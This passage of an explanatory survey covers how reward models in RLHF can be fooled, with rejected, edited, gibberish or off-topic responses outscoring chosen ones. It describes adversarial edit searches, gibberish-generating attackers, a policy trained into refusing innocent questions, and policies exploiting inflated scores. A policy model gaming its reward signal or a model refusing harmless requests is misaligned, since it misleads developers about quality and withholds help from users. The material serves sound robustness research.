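# Reward models as adversarial targets: when rejected or irrelevant responses outscore chosen ones

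## How a reward model learns to score responses

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Developers of language models use these scores where no rule can check an answer, such as when judging whether an explanation is clear or a summary is faithful. They use the scores to choose which of several responses a user sees, or to train a language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that became widely known through ChatGPT. A persistent weakness of reward models is that they can score a response that people rejected, or one unrelated to the prompt, above the response people preferred. Any system that relies on the score will then favour the worse response.

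### Preference pairs

Reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, then labels the better response "chosen" and the other "rejected." *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the need for comparisons with two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, but a reader can say which is better.

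Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts with *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). For OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The labels are noisy. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a reward model has no consistent set of judgments to learn from. Many newer datasets take their labels from a strong language model instead of people.

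### The scoring head

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that can already follow instructions. They replace the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with a small linear layer called the scoring head. The network converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each token. The scoring head multiplies each number in the last token's hidden state by a learned weight and adds the results to get the score.

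The head defines one direction in the space of hidden states. Training adjusts the head and the network so that chosen responses have hidden states further along that direction than rejected ones. Any other text whose hidden state is far along that direction will also score highly.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

To turn comparisons into a training signal, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for ranking competitors, such as sports teams, by the results of their matches. It gives each competitor a strength and sets the probability that one beats another to its share of their combined strength. If the strengths are exponentials of scores, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the reward model $r$ predicts

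$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The difference inside the brackets is the margin, $m$. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m),$$

which is small when the reward model gives a high probability to the choice that the annotator made. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

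Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The margin is 1.5, the predicted preference is $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$, and the loss is $-\log 0.82 \approx 0.20$. If the scores are swapped, the margin is −1.5, the predicted preference is 0.18, and the loss is 1.70. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is also about four and a half times as large, so pairs in the wrong order influence training most. Training also keeps widening margins that are already positive, because the loss never reaches zero. Increasing the margin from 1.5 to 3.0, for example, cuts the loss from 0.20 to 0.05.

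The Bradley-Terry model suits sports leagues better than text, because a team plays many matches, while each response in a typical preference dataset appears in only one comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a chatbot league table that ranked 130 models from 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per model. One comparison is too little to estimate a response's strength, so the reward model has to predict each score from features of the text. Every score, even for a response in the training set, is therefore an extrapolation from responses with similar features.

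Sun and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons and a smooth enough true reward, the learned reward converges to the true one up to an added constant. Their bound applies to the average error over pairs like those in the training data. They also point out that most uses of a reward model don't require this convergence, because a badly calibrated score is still useful if it puts responses in the right order. The formal test for a fooled reward model also checks the order of responses.

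### What the loss leaves open

Adding 100 to both scores in the worked example gives 102.0 and 100.5. The margin is still 1.5, so the loss is still 0.20. Adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can differ between prompts. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a response that scores 2.0 on one prompt need not be better than one that scores 1.0 on another. Developers often shift the scores to a convenient zero after training. For InstructGPT, they set the average score of the labellers' own demonstrations to zero.

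The free constant does little harm when the competing responses all answer the same prompt. A more serious problem is that some kinds of text never appear in the comparisons. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, one for how clearly a response is written and one for whether it addresses the prompt. If both responses in every training pair address the prompt, the relevance part is the same for both and cancels out of the margin. A reward model that gives relevance no weight then fits the data exactly as well as one that gives it a lot. Real networks do not separate the two so neatly, but the example shows why the selection of pairs limits what a reward model can learn. Annotators mostly compare fluent attempts at the same task, so their choices carry little information about gibberish or about a good answer to a different question.

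Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, does not reveal this gap. It is the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response scores above the rejected one, and those pairs normally come from the same source as the training pairs. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much reward models with equal accuracy can still differ. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five pretrained networks five times. The pretrained networks differed only in random seed. At the largest of the three sizes, the 25 models for each task had nearly the same accuracy, averaging 71.4% on summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on helpful dialogue (standard deviation 0.6 points).

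When two reward models built on different pretrained networks each picked the best of 16 new responses to a prompt, they disagreed more than half the time. Some of that disagreement could be harmless, since several of the 16 may be about equally good. But near-ties would not explain why reward models built on other pretrained networks also gave the winners markedly lower scores than the model that had picked them. Where the preference data did not determine how to score a response, the score depended on the random seed of the pretraining run.

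A reward model can, however, still score responses well outside its training data if the new task is similar. Stiennon and colleagues applied reward models trained on summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles. The larger model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). But news summaries are still fluent summaries of the text they accompany, so this result is weak evidence about how reward models score wholly different kinds of responses.

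### Where the scores go

The language model that writes the responses is the policy. In best-of-$n$ selection, the policy stays as it is. It produces $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} r(x,y).$$

Developers can also use reward models for rejection sampling, in which they draw perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt and fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring ones. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four responses to each, developers can keep either the best response to each prompt or the five highest-scoring responses overall. The second rule takes two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. It compares scores across prompts, but the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't calibrate them for that comparison because it leaves each prompt's scores free to shift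 by a constant. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that developers also use reward models to filter existing datasets and evaluate finished systems.

In RLHF, the score changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. To stop the policy from drifting too far, developers keep a copy of it from before this stage, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and subtract a penalty for departing from it. The policy $\pi$ then maximises

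$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. For a single response, the penalty is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that scores 2.0 and is 20 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model has a reward of about $2.0 - 0.3 = 1.7$ after the penalty. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few responses and keeps its responses close to the kind that the reward model saw in training.

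Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, which lets them write the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities. Substituting that expression into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

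$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

The constant for each prompt cancels, leaving the earlier loss with a log-ratio in place of each score. Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and does not use a reward model to score the policy's new responses. This removes a separate scorer that the policy could exploit, but the gap in the data remains. As Lambert explains, DPO can lower the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability moves to responses that are not in any pair.

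Some language models are still trained against an explicit reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented language model, used one instead of DPO for tasks that no automatic checker can grade, so that the reward would act on the policy's own responses. Only the prompts came from a public preference dataset, and an open reward model with eight billion parameters scored all the responses.

### The policy as an adversary

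In computer security, an adversary searches for inputs that make a system fail. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) applies the term to the policy in RLHF, whether or not the policy has any intent. If one in a thousand of the policy's responses is poor but mistakenly receives a very high score, the training step makes that response more probable. Similar responses then appear more often in the next round, score highly again and become more probable still. When a good response mistakenly receives a low score, similar responses become rarer, so the error doesn't spread, though it isn't corrected either. Optimisation therefore favours responses that the reward model overestimates. Best-of-$n$ selection has the same bias without any training, because it picks the highest-scoring response and an inflated score can put a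 poor response first.

The reward model is trained on a limited set of pairs and stays fixed while the policy's responses keep changing. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) attributes the reward model's failures to this mismatch, since no set of human annotations covers everything a policy might write. The KL penalty slows the change in responses but doesn't correct the reward model's mistaken scores.

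The pattern is older than chatbots. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an agent that learned to play an Atari game from a frozen reward model. During training, the reward assigned by the model rose while the actual game score collapsed. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports a less dramatic case with language models, in which policies trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused to answer innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored those refusals highly, but a different reward model, not used in training, penalized them. The two reward models did not conflict in this way on a dataset of harmful prompts, where refusing is the right response.

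## The ranking condition that shows a reward model has been fooled

In February 2026, Tamber and colleagues proposed a test for reward models that needs no definition of harm. A reward model has made a ranking error if it scores a rejected or irrelevant response above the chosen one, even if someone has manipulated that response. Reward models are easier to test than chatbots because they return a score. To show that a chatbot has failed a safety test, researchers first have to decide which answers are harmful, and they often disagree.

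The proposal also covers two kinds of model used in search. A dense retriever converts a query and every passage in a collection into lists of numbers and scores each passage by how closely its list matches the query's. A reranker then reads the query together with each of the top-scoring passages to improve their order. Both fail in the same way as a reward model when an irrelevant passage outscores a relevant one. In search, the attackers are people who plant advertising or misinformation, while in RLHF the attacker is the policy. But an attack built for one kind of model can be tried on the others, and Tamber and colleagues ran the same edit searches on all three.

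Let $\mathcal{E}(y_r)$ be all the texts that an attacker could make from the rejected response $y_r$ with the permitted edits. The ranking condition is

$$r(x, y') \le r(x, y_c) \quad \text{for every } y' \in \mathcal{E}(y_r).$$

In the earlier example, the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. Suppose an attacker swaps words in the rejected response until it scores 2.1. The margin falls from 1.5 to −0.1, and the predicted probability that people prefer the chosen response falls from 82% to about 48%. The reward model has failed because it now ranks the rejected response above the chosen one.

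The condition must hold for every edited response, so a single one that scores too highly disproves it. Proving it is almost impossible, because even a brief response has far more possible edits than anyone could score. A search that finds no counterexample may just have been too short.

### How studies count a success

The tests used in studies of reward models define "success" differently. Tamber and colleagues used one test for edits to rejected responses and another for sentences inserted into chosen ones. Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model to write bad responses that score highly, a method called Adv-RM. They compared the score from the reward model under attack (the proxy reward) with a gold reward that stands for true quality. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to produce meaningless text and compared the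 text's scores with those of GPT-5's answers. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) mostly made the same change to both responses in a pair and checked whether their ranking stayed the same.

| Test | What counts as a success | What the study counts |
|---|---|---|
| Edited rejected response | An edited version outscores the chosen response | Rejected responses, three per prompt |
| Inserted sentence | The chosen response scores higher with an unrelated sentence than without it | Single insertions, 100 per response |
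| Adv-RM, standard | Proxy and gold rewards put two responses in opposite orders | One pair per prompt |
| Adv-RM, strict | The proxy score is above average and the gold score is more than 1.96 standard deviations below average | One response per prompt |
| GPT-5 reference | The response outscores GPT-5's answer to the same prompt | Single responses, eight per prompt |
| Same change to both | The rejected response now outscores the chosen one | Fall in accuracy over all pairs |

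When the edit test succeeds, it shows that an edited rejected response can outscore the chosen one. The reward model has made an error only if the edited response is still worse than the chosen one, which the test assumes.

The insertion test makes a safer assumption, because a random sentence from Wikipedia almost never improves an answer. But an insertion that raises the score can also be trivial. If the sentence raises a chosen response from 2.0 to 2.05, that response still correctly outranks the rejected one at 0.5. The error matters only when the original response is compared with the padded copy. In one of the paper's examples, a refusal of a harmful request scored higher after the researchers added an opening line saying the model had been jailbroken.

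Adv-RM's standard criterion is met when the proxy reward $r$ and the gold reward $g$ disagree about a pair:

$$r(x,y_1) > r(x,y_2) \quad \text{while} \quad g(x,y_1) < g(x,y_2).$$

If the two responses are about equally good, a tiny error in either reward is enough to meet the standard criterion. Bukharin and colleagues found that this sometimes happened by chance, so they added the strict version for experiments in which another reward model supplied the gold score. The choice of criterion greatly affects the measured success of weak attacks. One that replaces words with synonyms succeeded on 18.8% of test prompts under the standard criterion and on none under the strict one.

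The strict criterion flags a single response, rather than comparing two, when the proxy reward scores it above the policy's average for that prompt and the gold reward scores it near the bottom. The cut-off for the gold reward is 1.96 standard deviations below average, which Bukharin and colleagues describe as the lowest 5% of scores, though on a bell curve it would mark the lowest 2.5%. Such errors would do the most damage in training, but identifying them depends on the accuracy of the gold reward. The gold reward here was Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which Adv-RM fooled 83% of the time by human judgement in a separate experiment.

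The gibberish test hardly depends on a judge, because anyone can see that code fragments mixed with stray words from several languages are a worse answer than GPT-5's. Zhang and colleagues also scored sequences of random tokens, which almost never beat the reference, so a success doesn't just show that the reward model gives high scores to unfamiliar text. However, the score to beat varies from prompt to prompt, because it is the score the reward model gave GPT-5's answer. Two of the references shown in the paper scored 28.75 and 30.63, compared with an average of 17.48.

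Wu and colleagues changed both responses because few edits leave quality exactly as it was. Putting quotation marks around a response keeps its meaning but arguably makes its style worse, so a lower score could be fair. But if both responses get quotation marks, their order should stay the same. In their benchmark's maths problems, the correct solutions always presented the final answer in one format and the incorrect ones in another. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. The drawback of changing both responses is that a real attacker would improve the score of one and leave the other alone.

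### Why the success rates cannot be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two requirements for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate the same quantity, and the measurements must be accurate enough to support the comparison. The paper is about jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules, but both requirements apply equally to reward models.

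The number of tries is one reason that rates can measure different things. If a single try succeeds with probability $p$, and tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each try has a 1% chance of success, 392 tries will succeed at least once 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because researchers in an earlier jailbreak study had generated that many responses per prompt with their own method, then picked the most promising one to judge. The study reported 89% success, against 31% for a rival method, but the rival had only one response per prompt, so the gap does not show which method is better.

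Tamber and colleagues' results have the same problem. Against their three-billion-parameter reward model without adversarial training, edit searches succeeded on at least 93% of rejected responses, while inserted sentences succeeded only 2.3% of the time. Each search could score more than 100,000 candidates, whereas each insertion was a single try, so these rates don't show that the model is 40 times as vulnerable to edits. If every insertion had an independent 2.3% chance of success, 100 separate tries on the same response would succeed at least once about 90% of the time.

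The true figure could be much lower, because successes tend to cluster on particular prompts. Zhang and colleagues count successes both by response and by prompt for one attack on a reward model built from the language model Qwen. Of 800 gibberish responses, eight per prompt, 743 (92.9%) beat their references. At least one response succeeded on 94 of the 100 prompts. If each response had independently had a 92.9% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded on practically every prompt, so the six remaining prompts were probably much harder to attack. When a paper reports only one of these counts, readers can't calculate the other.

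An attack's measured success rate also depends on the judge. When Bukharin and colleagues used the synonym attack on a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, DeepSeek-R1 counted 56% of attempts as successes, human annotators about 20%, and Llama 405B 2%. For Adv-RM's attacks on the Nemotron 70B model, human annotators counted 83% as successes and Llama 405B counted 24%. The human samples were small, at 50 per method, but that can't explain gaps this large. Bukharin and colleagues point out that a language model judge may be fooled by the same responses that fool the reward model, which would make an attack look less successful than it is.

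Even equally accurate judging can distort a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate as

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. In their example, attacks on two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. For one system, the judge recognises 90% of successes but also accepts 30% of failures, giving a measured rate of 60%. For the other, the shares are 76% and 16%, giving 46%. The systems appear to differ by 14 points when they do not differ at all.

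Reported success rates for attacks on chatbots also depend on how success is defined. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) cites earlier work in which stricter criteria lowered the reported success of popular attacks. So comparing the 100% that Zhang and colleagues report for one of their gibberish attacks with the 93% from an edit search does not show which attack is stronger or which reward model is weaker. Comparisons are much more reliable within a study that holds the prompts, the criterion and the number of tries fixed.

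### Whether an edited response is still worse

The edit search keeps any change that raises the score and gives the edited response its original label. The procedure doesn't prevent edits that improve a rejected response, and if an edit does improve it, a higher score may be correct.

One of the paper's examples raises this doubt. The prompt is a request for instructions for building a hateful tool. The chosen response is a refusal, and the rejected response is an eight-step guide. Tamber and colleagues edited the guide from step six onwards, using a language model that proposes words to fit the surrounding text. After 195 swaps, the guide outscored the refusal, but its ending had become a clumsy disclaimer that sharing such content is dangerous and creating it is illegal. A reward model trained to prefer safe responses should score that ending higher than the original.

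This does not make the new order right, since the first five steps are unchanged and most people would presumably still prefer the refusal. But the edited response is less bad than the original, so part of the score increase is deserved, and the test does not separate that part from the error. Separating them is harder when the edits are more readable. Swaps chosen from the reward model's gradients, or random changes to characters, mostly produce nonsense. Scrambling a harmful guide may make it less useful to someone who wants to follow it, but hardly anyone would choose the scrambled version over a clear refusal.

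Tamber and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in a smaller test, which counted any score increase after one edit as a failure. They write that many of the word swaps that raised scores might have been valid in context, and that small increases may not matter. Human annotators could settle the question for a sample of edited responses by comparing them again with the chosen ones, much as Bukharin and colleagues did for Adv-RM's attacks.

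Some labels are doubtful even before a response is edited, because annotators often disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons with the same participants, who preferred the same response as before in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The paper then dropped the "slightly better" pairs from its tests of reward models. If people would often reverse their own preference on a pair, an edit that reverses the reward model's ranking is weak evidence that the model has been fooled.

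Annotators disagree for reasons beyond carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces the disagreement to differences over length, format and taste, and over whether and how a model should refuse. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated ratings often fall into distinct groups, so an average can hide that two groups want different things. Other pairs have a right answer, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) notes that ordinary annotators can't easily identify it when the prompt needs a specialist. Even expertise and clear instructions may not remove all the doubt. In a blind check of legal answers for *LegalRewardBench* (2026), agreement was only around 80%, although annotators had a detailed scoring guide.

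Annotators agree much more in some datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which supplied part of the training data for Tamber and colleagues' reward models, reports a weighted kappa of 0.890. Kappa measures agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and the weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily. High values can partly reflect which ratings the developers kept. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after several changes, including keeping only the three annotators who agreed most out of as many as five.

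The best evidence that benchmark labels are accurate comes from a 2025 paper. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* sampled 50 items from those that ten leading reward models most often got wrong on RewardBench, a widely used set of preference pairs. Bad labels should be most common there, yet a majority vote of three new annotators matched the original label 98% of the time. Tamber and colleagues used RewardBench 2, a harder successor with different prompts, so this result is encouraging but doesn't verify their labels.

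The choice of test prompts probably helps as well. Each prompt came with one chosen and three rejected responses. Tamber and colleagues discarded every prompt on which any of the tested models already scored a rejected response above the chosen one, then drew 100 from the rest. Every flip in the test must therefore come from the edits. A label is also less likely to be wrong if every model scored the chosen response highest before the attack.

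The filter also makes the sample unrepresentative. The three-billion-parameter reward model scored only 65.3% on RewardBench 2, so many prompts must have dropped out, and these were the ones on which at least one model was weakest. A success rate on the remaining prompts measures how well correct rankings survive an attack, not how often the ranking was wrong to begin with, and a real policy can exploit those mistakes without any adversarial edits. The set also depends on which models were in the study, since adding one weak model could remove prompts for all the others.

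### How the search budget changes the verdict

Tamber and colleagues use beam search, which improves several edited texts at once. At each step, it makes a few variants of every text it has kept, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The size of the search depends on how many texts it keeps, how many variants of each it makes and how many steps it takes.

The attacks on retrievers used two search sizes and simple edits that insert, delete, duplicate or swap characters and words. The smaller search kept 8 texts, tried 8 variants of each and ran for up to 128 steps, scoring up to about 8,200 candidates. The larger search kept 16 texts, tried 16 variants of each and ran for up to 512 steps, scoring up to about 131,000. An attack succeeded if an irrelevant passage ranked first among 8.8 million passages.

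| Retriever | Smaller search | Larger search |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Adversarial training on simple edits | 9.3% | 78.0% |

Adversarial training appears to prevent 87% of the successful attacks with the smaller search, but it prevents only 22% with the larger one. A researcher who ran only the smaller search could reasonably have reported that the problem was nearly solved.

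The training did make attacks take more steps. In the larger search, the average rose from 63 to 263. Failed searches count as 512 steps in that average, so it understates how many edits the most resistant passages would need. Step counts are still informative when every attack succeeds. An attack that uses the retriever's gradients to choose replacement tokens always succeeded against both the original retriever and one trained with a combination of defences, but the defences raised the average number of steps from 16 to 24.

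These figures are for retrievers, and the effect may differ in size for reward models, though probably not in direction. Howe and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that attack success rises smoothly as attackers use more computation, whether or not the language model has had adversarial training. The success rate may never level off, so a low rate means little unless the paper also reports how much computation the attackers used.

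### What the order leaves out

The ranking condition depends only on whether a rejected response outscores the chosen one, not on the margin. If the chosen response scores 2.0, a rejected response counts as one flip whether it scores 2.1 or 40. Best-of-$n$ selection between the two responses would also give the same result in either case. Policy training often responds to the size of the score as well, so a large error can do more harm than a small one. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found averaged 43.8 in their strongest attack, against 17.5 for GPT-5's answers, whereas an edit search only has to slightly exceed the chosen response's score. Such gaps are hard to compare across reward models because each has its own scale.

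A reward model can also make a serious error without failing the test. If edits raise the rejected response from 0.5 to 1.9, the chosen response still scores higher, but its margin shrinks from 1.5 to 0.1 and the predicted preference for it falls from 82% to 52%.

A flip also doesn't show that a policy would ever write the text. The edit search can use 131,000 reward-model scores on one rejected response. In Tamber and colleagues' RLHF runs, the policy wrote four responses per prompt in a single pass through the data, or roughly 330,000 responses per run. A policy can reuse a trick from one prompt on others, so it doesn't need a full search each time, but it first has to find the trick by chance. A model that normally writes fluent prose is unlikely to discover hundreds of precise character swaps that way.

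Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker two advantages that an ordinary policy lacks. A fixed mapping turned its fluent output into gibberish before scoring, and there was no KL penalty. Their strongest gibberish scored about 26 points more than GPT-5's answers, and responses could run to 2,048 tokens. By a rough calculation, even with a weak penalty of $\beta = 0.01$, a policy that always wrote one such response of that length would lose more than those 26 points if the reference model gave each token a probability below about 28%. Most gibberish would fall well below that, although repetitive text becomes easier to predict, which reduces the penalty. The edit test, by contrast, can miss bad responses that a policy could write from scratch, because it covers only texts that can be reached from a known rejected response.

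## Irrelevant, off-topic and better-styled responses that win without an attack

A policy can exploit a reward model without gibberish or hundreds of character swaps if the model already misranks fluent text. Tamber and colleagues excluded such cases from their attacks. Tests on ordinary responses show how common these cases are and which kinds of bad response score too highly.

### Errors on RewardBench 2

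*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, a reward model succeeds only if it scores the chosen response above all three rejected ones. Random scoring would succeed 25% of the time, compared with 50% if there were only one rejected response. About 70% of the prompts are unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. Malik and colleagues also checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common evaluations, since a reward model may do well on public test questions just because it was trained on them.

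The best reward model in the paper was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. It averaged 84.1% across the six domains.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected responses | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
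| Maths | 183 | They reach a wrong answer | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | They comply where the right response is to decline | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong answers to a question with several right ones | 81.2 |

Even this model ranked a rejected response first on a third of the prompts with a precise rule and on more than a fifth of the maths prompts. Most other models did much worse on the rule prompts. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 37.5% on them, not far above guessing. Reward models that led the original RewardBench typically scored at least 20 points lower on the new version.

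Label quality differs between domains. Programs checked whether responses obeyed the precise rules, and people checked every maths item. For factuality, Malik and colleagues kept a label only if two language models independently agreed on it. For Focus, a language model rewrote each prompt slightly, and answers to the rewritten prompt became the rejected responses. The team checked this method but not every response, so some "off-topic" answers may suit the original prompt. There can't be many, because the best model scored 98.4% on Focus.

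The top score has hardly moved since. In a June 2026 comparison, *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang et al., 2026) still lists the same Skywork model as the best of those that return a single score. Qwen3.5-27B, a general language model, reached 81.1% when prompted to judge the responses and 85.0% when it could also consult written criteria and run checks, which takes more computation than a single score.

Leading reward models rarely prefer an off-topic answer on Focus, whose pairs are an easy test of relevance. Most of them scored above 90%, while some general chatbots acting as judges did worse (80.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro). Off-topic answers win more often when the pairs are harder.

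### What the benchmark score predicts

A benchmark that tests rankings should predict best-of-$n$ selection well, since both depend only on which response scores highest. Malik and colleagues had an eight-billion-parameter language model write 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard evaluations, including maths, coding and factual questions. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring responses. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark average and the quality of the responses it selected was 0.87. Scores on Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven evaluations measures what they test.

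Benchmark scores were much less predictive of results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained a policy with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine evaluations before this training, and a version trained with DPO scored 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the DPO level.

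The reward model's origin mattered more. Training often failed to improve the policy when its reward model came from a different starting model, even if that reward model was near the top of the benchmark. Results also dropped when the reward model had learned from a different set of prompts than the policy was training on. Malik and colleagues recommend using a high-scoring reward model's training recipe instead of the finished model itself. A plausible reason is that a reward model is most reliable on text like its own training data, and a benchmark with responses from 20 different models can't show how well it will score one particular policy's responses.

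The original RewardBench was a worse guide. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on it correlated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues suspect that developers may have tuned their models to that benchmark, because scores on the two versions agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those Malik's team had trained.

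### How far the score depends on the prompt

Ordinary preference pairs do little to train a reward model to score relevance. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models do so anyway. Their benchmark, Contrast Instructions, pairs two similar prompts that have different answers, such as what RAM stands for and what ROM stands for. Each answer is a good one that people preferred for its own prompt. In one version of the test, the reward model scores each answer as a response to the RAM question and should score "random access memory" higher. In the other, it scores one answer as a response to each question and should give the matching question the higher score.

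Shen and colleagues built the pairs from four datasets, covering technical questions, translation, summaries and paraphrases. They used a separate model to measure how similar two prompts were, and kept pairs that were close in wording but not equivalent. They then trained reward models on the same four datasets, starting from LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model. These reward models were right 75.6% of the time on ordinary held-out pairs. They were right 53.6% of the time when they had to match an answer to its prompt and 49.4% when they had to match a prompt to its answer, compared with 50% for guessing.

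Some of the pairs are hard for anyone. In one, both German sentences report that the same earthquake in Indonesia killed 410 people, so either English translation nearly fits. Three of the authors, voting on 100 examples, got about 82% right. The reward models scored about 30 points lower, a gap too large for ambiguous pairs to explain.

A chatbot can stay on topic even when it is trained with a reward model that can't tell which question an answer belongs to. Shen and colleagues trained one policy with a standard reward model, which had this weakness, and another with a reward model that had also seen swapped answers in training. Human raters gave the two policies almost the same marks for relevance, 92.4% and 92.2%. The second policy scored higher on usefulness, 57.8% against 50.9%, and raters preferred its answers in 42% of comparisons and the first policy's in 31%. Both policies started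 from a language model that already answered the question, so neither had much opportunity to exploit the weakness.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) deleted the question from the reward models' input. These models score maths solutions and are trained on solutions marked correct or incorrect, not on preference pairs, so the results may not carry over exactly to the reward models in RLHF. The policy averaged 64.4% on four sets of maths problems with no selection. The average rose to 66.5% when a scorer with 1.5 billion parameters picked the best of 16 solutions. Without the question, the same scorer still reached 66.1%, keeping about four-fifths of the gain.

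A weaker policy left more room for selection to help. An eight-billion-parameter scorer raised the policy's average from 24.8% to 35.2% by choosing the highest-scoring of eight solutions. When the scorer wasn't shown the question, the average was 32.2%. But when Xu and colleagues paired the solutions with the wrong questions, it was only 24.0%, slightly worse than taking one solution at random.

Xu and colleagues conclude that these models reward coherent reasoning more than an understanding of the problem. The wrong-question result complicates that reading, because a scorer that ignored the question would not have lost its whole advantage. Changing the numbers in a question also altered the scores more than deleting the question did. The scorers evidently compare the solution with the question when there is one. They can often rank solutions without it, since a written solution repeats most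 of the numbers and states the quantity to be found. All the candidates in a best-of-$n$ test also attempt the same problem, so the scorer can rank them by the quality of the working alone. Ranking solutions without the question is therefore easier than spotting a good solution to a different problem.

*Poolwise* (2026) provides related evidence for general-purpose reward models. It reports how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than among the responses to one prompt. For four reward models, this share was 36% to 45% on single-turn conversations, and it rose to 46% to 60% when the same generic prompt replaced all the real ones. Much of the difference between prompts must therefore come from the text of the responses. In three of the models, the prompt also has some influence of its own, since an empty reply tended to score higher on prompts whose real responses also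 scored well (correlations of 0.36 to 0.55). In the fourth, this correlation was practically zero.

### Thirteen kinds of flawed response

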